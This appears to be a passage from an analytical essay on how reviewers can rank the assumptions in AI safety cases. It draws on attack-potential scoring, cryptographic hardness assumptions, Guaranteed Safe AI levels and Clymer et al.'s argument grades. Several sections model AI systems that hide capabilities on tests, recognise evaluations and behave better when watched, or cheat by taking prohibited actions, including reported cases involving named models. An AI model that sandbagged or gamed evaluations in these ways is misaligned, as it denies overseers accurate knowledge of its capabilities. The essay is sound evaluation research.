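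Data on past attacks can mislead defenders. In an invented example, type A attacks succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46%) and type B attacks 110 times out of 1,011 (11%), so the defenders strengthen their protection against A. They don't know that skilled attackers mostly used A and unskilled attackers mostly used B. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and unskilled attackers in 5% and 10%. Both groups do about twice as well with B, so if the new defences push attackers from A to B, those attackers will roughly double their success rate.

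A developer's log of attempts to misuse its model could mislead in the same way if it doesn't show who made each attempt. More entries would then make the developer more confident without making its conclusions more accurate. Hidden differences of this kind can also distort accident data, but an adversary, unlike a faulty weld, can switch to another method once someone starts checking for the first.

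### Points for difficulty

Security evaluators mostly rate an attack by how much it would demand of the attacker, rather than by how likely it is. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for an international certification scheme, calls this the attack potential. It grades attackers as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. Evaluators then try to break the product, acting as an attacker of the required grade.

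Security evaluators grade an attack by adding up points for the time it takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general scoring table with a variant for smartcards, which scores finding a weakness and exploiting it separately. O'Donoghue chairs the group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and software.

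Two hypothetical attacks need only public knowledge and easy access to the product. In the first, an unskilled person with ordinary equipment spends more than four months each on finding a weakness and exploiting it. In the second, a team of experts from several fields needs less than a day for each stage, but also several expensive purpose-built devices. In the smartcard columns, the first number is for finding the weakness and the second for exploiting it.

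| | General table: unskilled person | General table: expert team | Smartcard table: unskilled person | Smartcard table: expert team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | 1 | 6 + 10 | 1 + 3 |
| Expertise | 0 | 8 | 0 + 0 | 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge and access | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 9 | 1 + 2 | 7 + 8 |
| **Total** | **19** | **18** | **19** | **32** |

The same two attacks are ranked differently by the two tables: the unskilled person's attack scores as slightly harder than the experts' on the general table, but much easier on the smartcard table. In the smartcard scheme, a product whose easiest successful attack scores 19 resists only Basic attackers, while one whose easiest successful attack scores 32 resists High ones.

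Adding points means that the factors trade off at fixed rates. In the general table, the most expert team counts for 8 points and more than six months of work for 19, so time can add more than twice as many points as expertise. Common Criteria puts its account of attack potential in an annex marked "informative", meaning not binding, and describes it as an example of how to characterise attackers. The rates presumably reflect the settled judgment of people who have broken many products, which has some value. Justifying them as a measurement would require evidence that attacks with equal scores are about equally hard for the people who attempt them.

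Some of the differences between the tables are justified. O'Donoghue explains that smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting it from one card can be catastrophic for a whole class of devices. Physical attacks therefore matter a great deal, and specialised equipment deserves attention. Connected devices usually have separate keys and receive regular updates, and the main worry is an attack that someone can repeat remotely on many of them. Evaluators still apply the smartcard method to these devices because there are few accepted alternatives. A developer who used either table for an AI model would be adopting rates that other people chose for other products. The rates also go out of date when an AI agent can give an unskilled person an expert's skills for the price of a subscription.

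The grades are more useful than the points. A product that resists High attackers also resists Basic ones, so a higher grade is a logically stronger claim, and everyone can accept this ranking without agreeing on any attacker's motives. However, FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, notes that a test for resistance to Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need a Moderate or higher potential. A certificate therefore doesn't show how many stronger attackers exist or whether they are interested in attacking the product.

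A reviewer who wants to put the certificate on a probability scale needs both facts, because

P(successful attack) ≤ P(an attacker above the grade tries) + P(the grade is wrong).

The first term reintroduces the estimate of intent that the table left out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar complaint about the DHS assessment, arguing that an analysis of capabilities that largely ignores what is known about intent does not indicate how worrying bioterrorism is compared with other threats. Although leaving out motives makes attacks easier to compare with each other, it makes the risk of attack harder to compare with anything else.

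### A failed test and a hidden ability

When the possible adversary is the model, its motives affect how much other evidence is worth. Suppose that a developer has a 50% credence that its model has some dangerous capability. A model without the capability always fails the test for it. A capable model that tries its best fails only 10% of the time, and one that hides its ability fails 95% of the time. Write h for the chance that a capable model would hide. Such a model then fails with a probability of

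0.1 × (1 − h) + 0.95 × h = 0.1 + 0.85h.

Now the model fails. By Bayes' rule, the credence that it really lacks the capability becomes

0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.85h)] = 1 ÷ (1.1 + 0.85h).

This is 91% if the chance of hiding, h, is zero, 79% if it is 20%, and 66% if it is 50%. Barrett and colleagues' 19% estimate for scheming would also give 79%, if it could be used as h.

Suppose the safety case also assumes that staff can shut the system down within a day, and the reviewer holds this assumption at 85%. The assumption that the model lacks the capability ranks above it if she rules out hiding, but below it if she puts h at 20%. The order changes when h passes 9%. Her test result and her 85% for shutdown are the same in each case, so which assumption looks weaker depends on a third assumption, about the model's motives.

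More testing may not settle the question. If no capable model would hide, three failures on independent tests would raise her credence to 99.9%. But suppose h is 20%, and a hiding model has a 95% chance of keeping up the pretence through all the tests and otherwise gives itself away. Three failures then raise her credence only from 79% to 84%, and no number of further failures would raise it much more. The assumption about capability can therefore never overtake the one at 85%.

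With the same figures, a single failure should also make her more suspicious. The chance that the model is both capable and inclined to hide rises from 10% before the test to 15% after it, because most capable models that try their best would have passed. So the reassuring result makes the model more likely to be harmless, more likely to be deceptive, and less likely to be capable and honest.

The developer can improve matters without knowing the model's motives, by making it harder for the model to hide. If training on worked examples cut a hiding model's chance of failing from 95% to 50%, then with h at 20%, a failure would justify a credence of 85%, the same as for the shutdown assumption.

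Bayes' rule can still account for the hidden capability, as it did for attackers who do research. But a reviewer who scored capability, shutdown and motives separately and then sorted them would have missed that the capability score depends on the motives score. As in the forecasting problem with terrorists, h may also depend on what the developer does with the result. If the developer lifts safeguards whenever a model fails the test, a capable model that wants fewer safeguards has a reason to fail. A developer that keeps the safeguards either way removes that reason, so the same test result deserves more trust.

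### Counting misbehaviour

Perhaps the developer can measure h. Insurers can set burglary premiums from past records, even though burglars choose their targets and respond to locks, because there are many burglars, they act mostly independently, and the records go back a long way. If the developer ran a model thousands of times and counted how often it misbehaved, the count might give a frequency for the model's motives as good as any in engineering.

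Researchers have begun to count how often AI agents cheat in tests. If one model cheated in 1% of its runs and another in 60%, over thousands of runs, the difference would be very unlikely to be noise, and it would give reviewers a better reason than intuition to treat the two models differently.

A reviewer shouldn't use these rates as values of h. If she did, a failed capability test would justify a credence of 90% for the first model and 62% for the second. But cheating in a test usually means getting a higher score than the model has earned, while hiding a capability means getting a lower one. A model that cheats to get a good score may therefore be less likely to fail on purpose, or it may be more likely to, because both involve a willingness to break rules. The rates don't show which of these is true.

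Evaluators could test for hiding directly by giving a model a reason to score low, such as telling it that a high score will bring tighter restrictions, and seeing whether its score drops. A large drop would be good evidence that the model hides abilities when it has a motive. But the size of the drop would be a poor estimate of h, because the model's own motive might be stronger or weaker than the one the evaluators supplied.

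The counts also depend on how evaluators detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not prompt any model to cheat. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the record of each run, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. NIST, the US standards agency, checked the cheating it reports by hand, but it also warns against treating its figures as absolute claims about any model. If a monitor misses more of the cheating by a more capable model, that model can look more honest than it is.

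A rate also doesn't measure how much harm the misbehaviour would do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant. It also describes differences that a count would hide. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. A reviewer would want to know about this difference when predicting what either model would do under different rules.

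The comparison with burglary also fails because copies of one model share the same weights. A thousand runs are less like a thousand burglars than like one burglar observed a thousand times. If he has decided to wait for an unguarded bank, his record in guarded shops won't reveal it. Brown and Cox make a related point about a US military project to forecast political crises. A forecast that each country will carry on as before can score well on average, but it misses every conflict that starts or stops. Predicting that a model will behave well because it rarely misbehaved in past tests is the same type of forecast.

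### Models that notice the test

The risk of a model acting as an adversary matters less if the model can't tell a test from real use. If the model can tell them apart, evaluators may misread the results when a newer model misbehaves less often than an older one.

Better training might explain the improvement, but so might better recognition of tests. Suppose that an older model recognises a test in 20% of runs, and that it misbehaves in 2% of the runs it recognises and 10% of the rest. Its overall rate is

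0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

A newer model recognises the test in 70% of runs but otherwise behaves identically. Its rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

The measured rate has almost halved, but the newer model misbehaves just as often when it doesn't detect a test. Both models will misbehave 10% of the time in real use if the newer one never misclassifies real use as a test.

Evaluators can compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. This helps only if models mention the tests they detect, and a deceptive model would have a reason not to. The two sets of runs may also differ in other ways, since an artificial scenario is easier to recognise as a test and may be easier to behave well in.

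A reviewer with enough results of this kind can still narrow down h. For a model that rarely cheats and rarely mentions tests, she might rule out values above 5%. A failed capability test then justifies a credence of at least 87%, so the capability assumption ranks above the shutdown assumption at 85%, and she doesn't need to settle on a single value for h. For a model that behaves well but often mentions tests, she might only be able to narrow h to between 2% and 30%. The credence could then be anything from 74% to 90%, so she has no grounds for ranking either assumption above the other.

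## What ordering is left if there is no common scale?

A reviewer who can't rank a claim about a model's capabilities against a claim about shutting it down may still be able to rank many other pairs. She can rank some by logic alone, whatever her credences. She can rank others because one assumption does at least as well as the other on every criterion she cares about, or because her lowest probability for one is above her highest for the other.

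### Entailment in cryptography

If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, even when they are different kinds of assumption. For example, the empirical assumption that the model can't hold back in tests without the evaluators noticing entails the adversarial assumption that it isn't holding back unnoticed. A reviewer should therefore be at least as confident of the second as of the first, even if she finds motives much harder to judge than capabilities.

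Cryptographers rely heavily on this kind of order. Nearly all encryption depends on an unproved assumption that some calculation is too hard for an attacker. To compare two such assumptions, cryptographers try to prove that anyone who could break one could also break the other. In his 2003 paper *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Moni Naor precisely defined several of these assumptions, including two about the product N of two large random primes.

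The factoring assumption is that no attacker with a limited number of steps can recover the primes from N, except with a small probability. The RSA assumption concerns a widely used method of encryption and digital signatures. The attacker receives N, an exponent e and a target s, and must find a number a such that aᵉ leaves remainder s when divided by N. With N = 33, e = 3 and s = 5, the answer is 14, because 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5. Trying every number works here but would take far too long for an N with hundreds of digits.

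Someone who can factor N has a shortcut. Since 33 = 3 × 11, she calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looks for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. That number is 7, and 5⁷ leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, which is the answer. The same steps work for numbers of any size, so if factoring is easy, breaking RSA is easy too. Turned round, if RSA is hard to break, factoring must be hard:

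P(RSA is hard to break) ≤ P(factoring is hard).

Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, because there might be a way to find a without learning the primes.

Many newer encryption methods depend on lattices instead. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. Nobody has proved that a fast method for factoring would give a fast method for lattice problems, or the reverse, so entailment doesn't order these two assumptions.

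Other evidence might still show whether the factoring or the lattice assumption is safer. A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, but nobody has found a comparably fast quantum method for lattice problems in general. The lattice assumption is therefore clearly safer against an attacker with such a computer. The choice is less clear if the attacker has only ordinary computers, partly because mathematicians have been trying to factor numbers for much longer than they have worked on lattice problems.

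A third assumption, that *at least one* of the two problems is hard, is logically weaker than either of the others and so ranks above both. A developer can rely on it by encrypting data so that an attacker must break both methods. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers recommended such combinations, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

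An entailment is only useful if the assumption it starts from is easier to judge than the conclusion. Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who proves her signature scheme secure by assuming that nobody can forge a signature even after seeing many genuine ones. This is hardly different from assuming that the scheme is secure. A safety case that derives "the model won't cause harm" from "the model has no harmful tendencies" is circular in the same way.

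### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026 engineers used AI to factor two numbers from an old list of public RSA challenges. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored one with 862 binary digits, or bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to run on graphics chips. The calculation used a well-known algorithm, took about 4,900 chip-days and cost an estimated $414,000. Later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports Weis saying that this didn't affect the 2,048-bit keys in use today.

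The records show that someone with this much computing power can factor numbers of these sizes, and can therefore break RSA at these sizes. They don't change the order of the two assumptions.

They also make some claims about larger keys less plausible. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key is about as secure as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher, which would take about 2⁷⁴ steps to guess. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2⁸⁰ steps for factoring a 1,024-bit key and 2¹¹² for a 2,048-bit key. If these rough figures are right, the 1,024-bit key takes 64 times as much work as Lu's number, or about $26 million at his costs, and the 2,048-bit key takes about 275 billion times as much. Whether anyone will factor a 1,024-bit key now depends mostly on attackers' budgets, while factoring a 2,048-bit key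 still depends mostly on mathematical progress.

Another attack that September refuted a stronger assumption but not the factoring assumption. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed how to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures after temporary access to a device that signs numbers without the usual padding (extra data added before signing). According to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the attack takes about 1,380 years on one processor core, compared with 500,000 to a million years to factor the key. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), Google DeepMind's agents cut the attack's processor time by a factor of 3.5 in November. The agents also showed that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more.

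Three assumptions about 1,024-bit keys are involved, and each entails the next:

1. RSA is hard to break even for someone who has had access to the signing device.
2. RSA is hard to break for someone without that access.
3. Factoring is hard.

The forgery attack makes the first assumption false in practice but doesn't refute the other two. It doesn't show that breaking RSA without access is easier than factoring, because the access may be the only reason the attack takes less work than factoring.

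On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking some *structured* lattices, whose grids follow extra rules that make encryption more efficient. NPR reports that the attack doesn't affect RSA and would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A method that worked on every lattice would also work on the structured ones, so the hardness of structured lattices entails the hardness of lattices in general. This entailment allows confidence in the weaker, general assumption to rise while confidence in the stronger one falls.

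Two assumptions can still be dependent when neither entails the other. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party that breaks one cryptographic assumption can reduce trust in any other. Two days after Anthropic's release, the US National Security Agency warned of a different AI discovery that it didn't describe. In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, the agency also said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. People outside the agency had a reason to trust several assumptions slightly less, but didn't know which one was at risk.

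### Checking a refutation

Naor wanted a second way to compare assumptions, based on how easily someone could show they were false. Each test is a public challenge. Lu's challenge number was easy to publish, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone can check his answer with one division.

| Assumption | Naor's class | Checking a refutation |
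|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Efficiently falsifiable | Short challenge, quick check |
| RSA is hard to break | Falsifiable | The challenge may need many keys, in case only a few are weak |
| Difference RSA: a pair of RSA problems stays hard after the attacker has seen many solved examples | Somewhat falsifiable | The judge has to run the attacker's program |
| Knowledge of exponent: anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent behind them | None of these | It may be unclear whether the attacker has won |

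The first three rows are in the same order under entailment, since Difference RSA entails RSA and RSA entails factoring. The fourth row has no such link to the others in Naor's account, but it is the hardest to refute. Refuting it requires showing both that a program produces the right numbers and that no companion program could extract the exponent. The claim that a model isn't scheming is hard to refute for a similar reason.

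Naor's classes rank all four assumptions by testability, but not by plausibility. Surviving years of public challenges is some reason to trust an assumption that would be easy to refute if it were false. It is much weaker evidence for an assumption that nobody knows how to refute, though that assumption may be just as true.

### The ladders of Guaranteed Safe AI

A reviewer with several criteria can still rank one item above another if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. This is called dominance, and it doesn't require her to decide how much of one criterion is worth how much of another.

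*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components, and grades each component on its own ladder of levels. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. Each ladder starts at 0, for no model, no specification or no guarantee.

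| Component | Level 1 | A middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions | 4: formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
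| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc tests | 6: a method that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

In an invented example, one system controls a machine that makes DNA. Its world model is at level 4, meaning that someone has formally verified it against the laws of physics. Its specification is at level 3, a handwritten rule against making certain pathogens, and its verifier is at level 8. A second system gives medical advice. It has a machine-learned world model at level 2, a level 5 specification whose parts people have audited, and a verifier at level 9. The first system is better on the world model and the second on the other two components, so neither dominates. A system at levels 4, 5 and 9 would dominate both.

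Adding the levels gives 15 for the DNA machine and 16 for the medical adviser. But the ladders have different lengths. If each level is divided by the top level of its ladder before adding, the totals are 2.03 and 2.01, and the order reverses.

The levels don't show how much a weakness matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

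(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99% if ε is one in 100,000, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. A reviewer who knew ε could put this part of the argument on a probability scale, but she can't work out ε just from knowing that a world model is at level 2.

Even the order within a ladder is open to argument. Dalrymple and colleagues present their specification levels as one way to arrange the approaches. They also note that a formal proof at level 9 is enough, because a short program can check it even if no person could follow it, so reaching level 10 may add little. One system can also use different levels for different things, such as a strict model of its sensors and a loose one of human behaviour.

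The ladders rank approaches by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented", not by how likely they are to succeed. Approaches that would provide more safety may be less likely to succeed. For example, a specification that captured everything people want would be ideal, but the assumption that someone has written one is the least plausible on the ladder. A reviewer who adds plausibility as a fourth criterion may therefore find fewer systems that dominate others.

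### How criteria reduce the number of ordered pairs

Suppose that a reviewer scores assumptions on d criteria. The scores are independent, they can take any value on a continuous range, and each of two assumptions is equally likely to be ahead on any criterion. The first assumption then beats the second on all d criteria with a probability of (1/2)ᵈ, and the second beats the first with the same probability. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore

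2 × (1/2)ᵈ = 2¹⁻ᵈ.

Someone ranking assumptions can order every pair with one criterion. With two criteria she can expect to order half of the pairs, and with four, such as plausibility, modesty, testability and harm, only one in eight. If she has 20 assumptions, that is about 24 of 190 pairs.

Criteria are rarely independent, and positive correlation between them lets dominance order more pairs. In a simple model with d criteria, the first assumption's lead over the second on criterion i is Xᵢ − X₀, where X₀ is the same for every criterion and all the X's are independent draws from one distribution. The leads on any two criteria then have a correlation of 1/2. The first assumption wins on every criterion if X₀ is the smallest of the d + 1 draws and loses on every criterion if X₀ is the largest. Each case has a probability of 1/(d + 1), so the chance that one assumption dominates the other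 is 2/(d + 1). For four criteria this is 40%, compared with 12.5% if the criteria are independent. With perfect positive correlation, dominance orders every pair because all the criteria give the same ranking.

Negative correlation between criteria makes dominance less common, and if two criteria are exactly opposed, no assumption dominates another. Safety cases may tend in this direction, because a developer who can choose between two assumptions will normally reject one that is worse in every respect. Reviewers are then left to argue about the choices that involve a trade-off.

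Coarse grades make dominance more common, because an assumption can tie on some criteria and still dominate. With four independent criteria and three equally likely grades on each, one assumption dominates the other in 37% of pairs. But some of this order appears only because the grades leave out small differences that favor the dominated assumption.

### Ranges of probability

A reviewer who cares only about plausibility may still have a range of credences for each assumption instead of a single number. The strictest rule ranks one assumption above another only if its whole range is above the other's. An assumption at 0.85 to 0.95 ranks above one at 0.7 to 0.8. But an assumption at 0.6 to 0.9 cannot be ranked against the one at 0.7 to 0.8, because it could be less probable, at 0.65, or more probable, at 0.85.

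A looser rule ranks one range above another if both its bottom and its top are higher. It ranks 0.85 to 0.95 above 0.6 to 0.9, which the strict rule doesn't, although the actual probabilities could be 0.86 for the first and 0.89 for the second. It still gives no order between 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8, since the wider range has the lower bottom but the higher top.

Ranges alone can leave out how assumptions are related. In imprecise probability, the reviewer has a set of probability assignments, each of which gives every assumption an exact number and obeys the usual rules of probability. One assumption ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as probable in every assignment in the set. If one assumption entails another, the rules make the second at least as probable as the first in every assignment, so the two can be ordered even when their ranges overlap.

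Suppose a developer uses RSA signatures to protect its shutdown commands from tampering, and the reviewer has the ranges below. The numbers are invented. A line means the upper assumption is at least as probable as the lower one.

```
    Factoring is hard
        (93–99%)
            |
  RSA is hard to break
        (90–98%)
            |
Staff can shut the system      The model isn't holding
   down within a day                back unnoticed
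        (75–85%)                      (60–95%)
             \                          /
              \                        /
              The model can't hold back
                     unnoticed
                      (40–70%)
```

Two of the lines come from entailment, which puts factoring above RSA and "isn't holding back" above "can't hold back". The other two come from the ranges. By following the lines downwards, we can order seven of the ten pairs, including pairs of a conceptual and an empirical assumption. The three pairs with no order all involve the assumption that the model isn't holding back, because its range is so wide. If the reviewer could narrow that range to between 86% and 89%, all five assumptions would form a total order.

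Ranges still need exact numbers at their ends, and someone who doubts that the reviewer's credence is exactly 80% can equally doubt that her range ends at exactly 60%. The ends matter most when she knows very little. Suppose she starts with a range of 1% to 99% and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her range becomes 17% to 99.95%. If she had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, the bottom of her new range would be only 2%. If she had tried to express complete ignorance by allowing every probability above zero, the evidence would not have raised the bottom at all.

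### Keynes and the small improvement

John Maynard Keynes thought some probabilities can't be ranked against each other, even by a perfectly careful reasoner. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treated probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set contains the most experiments, the second varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a broader generalisation. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation is most probable, and that they weren't equally probable either.

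Keynes pictured probabilities as points on many different paths from impossibility to certainty. Two points on the same path can be ordered, but points on different paths may not be comparable unless the paths meet. Ramsey answered that he couldn't perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and preferred to measure beliefs by the bets people would accept, which is the approach behind the reference lottery.

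AI evaluators face a problem similar to Keynes's example. Suppose that one capability assumption, A, has passed 10,000 similar tests, another, B, has passed 200 highly varied ones, and a reviewer can't say which is more probable. If A then passes another 100 tests and she still can't rank the two, she has a reason not to call them equally probable. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this small-improvement test in 1986 to argue that some valuable things are incomparable.

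But the test doesn't show that A and B have no order. Someone looking at two large jars of beans may be unable to tell which contains more, even after adding a bean to the first, though each jar contains a definite number of beans. Similarly, there may be a correct ranking of A and B, given the evidence, that the reviewer can't work out.

The comparison could also be vague. No exact number of grains makes a heap, and "better supported than" may likewise have borderline cases, in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that A ranks above B. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that apparent incomparability is often vagueness. This reading fits claims about scheming or holding back particularly well, since those words have borderline cases too.

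### Evidence for one reading or another

Forced choices could help show whether reviewers know more about the order than they think. Researchers could collect pairs of assumptions that reviewers said they couldn't compare, require the reviewers to choose one from each pair anyway, and wait until the facts are known. The informative pairs are those in which one assumption turns out to be true and the other false. Reviewers with no information about the order would be right on about 100 of 200 such pairs, give or take seven. If they were right on 120, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the result would suggest that many of the pairs had an order that the reviewers partly knew. A score near 100 would be harder to interpret, because there might be no order or the reviewers might not know it.

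If an assumption is hard to rank because it is vague, exact wording should make it easier to rank. Researchers could test this by replacing "the model is holding back" with "the model scores at least five points lower when a high score would lead to tighter restrictions", and then with a different exact definition. If reviewers can rank the assumption under each definition, but its rank depends on the definition, the difficulty came from the vague wording.

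Keynes's view would gain support if reviewers still struggled to rank the assumptions when they had exact wording, the same evidence and more time to think, and if their forced choices were no better than chance and often changed when they were asked again. A hidden ranking could still exist, as its defenders might argue, but a regulator could not use it if no competent reviewer could find it.

Researchers could already run some of these comparisons. Tests settle many empirical assumptions about capabilities within months, and in 2026 mathematicians and AI systems settled several conjectures that had been open for decades. Assumptions about motives would be much harder to include, because researchers need to know who was right. They know this for models they trained to hold back, such as those Jang and colleagues built, but a reviewer's skill at judging planted motives may not carry over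 to motives that nobody planted.

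## How have analysts rated different kinds of argument side by side?

A reviewer who doubts that one number is enough can give each argument several separate ratings. Clymer and colleagues did this in March 2024 for arguments that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe. They illustrate their four categories of argument with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he could steal it but is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe (deference).

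### Grades for sixteen arguments

Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen arguments on three criteria.

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practicality**: how soon could someone make the argument? | Needs breakthroughs unlike any so far | Needs research of a kind that is progressing steadily | Needs at most a year of implementation work at a leading AI company |
| **Maximum strength**: how much could it show at best? | Adds only supporting evidence | Could make the risk of catastrophe acceptable together with similar arguments | Could make the risk acceptable alone |
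| **Scalability**: how capable a system could it cover? | Only systems below the moderate level | Systems that automate half of cognitive work, by economic value, in a top-ten economy | Systems whose output people can't reliably check |

The next table gives their grades for six of the arguments.

| Argument | Central claim | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | The system can't do certain dangerous tasks | Strong | Strong | Weak |
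| Externalised reasoning | The system can't carry out a dangerous plan without writing it down | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Testbeds | Developers can predict how models with planted behaviour will act | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Modelling generalisation | Similarly trained models have behaved well in new situations | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Amplification | A trustworthy system stays trustworthy if people copy it or speed it up moderately | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
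| Formal certification | A proof shows that the model has a safety property | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Clymer and colleagues rate the argument from capability evaluations "strong" for maximum strength because a developer can sometimes show a wide margin of safety. Their example is GPT-2, a 2019 model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rate the argument "weak" for scalability because a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. That grade has held up, since developers now find this argument hardest to make for their strongest models.

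Only four of the 15 pairs in the table have one member that dominates the other. Externalised reasoning dominates capability evaluations and modelling generalisation, and testbeds dominate modelling generalisation and amplification. Formal certification, the most conceptual of the six, neither dominates nor is dominated by any of the others, because it has the lowest grade for practicality but the highest for everything else.

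This order depends on which of two conflicting grades is used. Clymer and colleagues grade the practicality of amplification as moderate in its heading but strong in the explanation that follows. If the grade is strong, amplification ties with testbeds and dominates modelling generalisation.

The grades for maximum strength also depend on a common scale. An argument is strong if it could bring the probability of catastrophe below an acceptable threshold, for which Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example. Rating both a proof and a set of capability tests "strong" therefore means judging that each could, at best, bring that probability below the same threshold. Rating a proof this way requires a judgment about the real world as well as about mathematics. Clymer and colleagues think the weakest point of a formal argument would probably be whether its assumptions apply to the real system.

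### Upper bounds and bits

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that almost nothing deserved a "strong" for maximum strength, even if people would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe. The critic considered any risk above 1% unacceptable. A co-author replied that the strength grades are upper bounds. A capability argument can be very strong for a model as weak as GPT-2, even if it is much less convincing for a newer one.

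The author also explained that an argument counts as highly practical if a version of *moderate* strength needs no fundamental research, so the grades for strength and practicality can describe different versions of the same argument. The critic thought externalised reasoning was practical but not yet strong, and that a strong version might come later but wasn't yet practical.

This can make an argument dominate a rival that none of its versions dominates. Suppose one version of an argument is graded strong on practicality and moderate on strength, and another is graded weak on practicality and strong on strength. The argument's combined grades are strong on both, so it dominates a rival whose only version is graded moderate on practicality and strong on strength. Neither version dominates the rival by itself, because the first is graded lower on strength and the second lower on practicality.

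The two people then began to measure evidence in bits. The number of bits in a piece of evidence is

log₂ [P(evidence | the system is safe) ÷ P(evidence | the system is dangerous)].

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds that the system is safe. Each bit doubles the odds, so three bits multiply them by eight.

The critic suggested that practical versions of the moderate-strength arguments might provide 0.3 to 1 bit. The author thought testbeds could provide 2 to 3 bits.

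| Bits | Likelihood ratio | Credence in safety, starting from 50% | Credence in safety, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 55% | 92% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 98.6% |

The critic had already agreed that "moderate" was a sensible grade for the testbeds the author had in mind. Measuring the evidence in bits showed that the two still disagreed about how much it was worth. It also showed an important point of agreement, which was that neither claimed a testbed would be enough. Even with 3 bits of evidence, a reviewer who started out 90% confident of safety would be left with a 1.4% chance of danger, which is above the critic's limit.

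Moving from 50% to 99.9% confidence takes about ten bits of evidence. Five arguments worth 2 bits each would provide that, but more than 30 would be needed if each were worth 0.3 bits. Bits add up like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent both given that the system is safe and given that it is dangerous. Several testbeds that rely on the same analogy between planted and natural behaviour don't meet this condition.

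Converting to bits didn't settle who was right. The author described the disagreement as a difference in intuitions, and neither explained how they got their figures.

A simple model shows what they may have disagreed about. Suppose researchers have a method for detecting models that only pretend to be well behaved. In a testbed, the method clears 90% of honest models and 10% of planted fakers. It also clears the developer's new model. If the method works as well on natural fakers as on planted ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, or 3.2 bits. If it can't detect natural fakers at all, it clears them 90% of the time and the result is worth nothing. Write c for the chance that it works equally well on natural fakers, and assume that otherwise it can't detect them. The likelihood ratio is then

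0.9 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8c).

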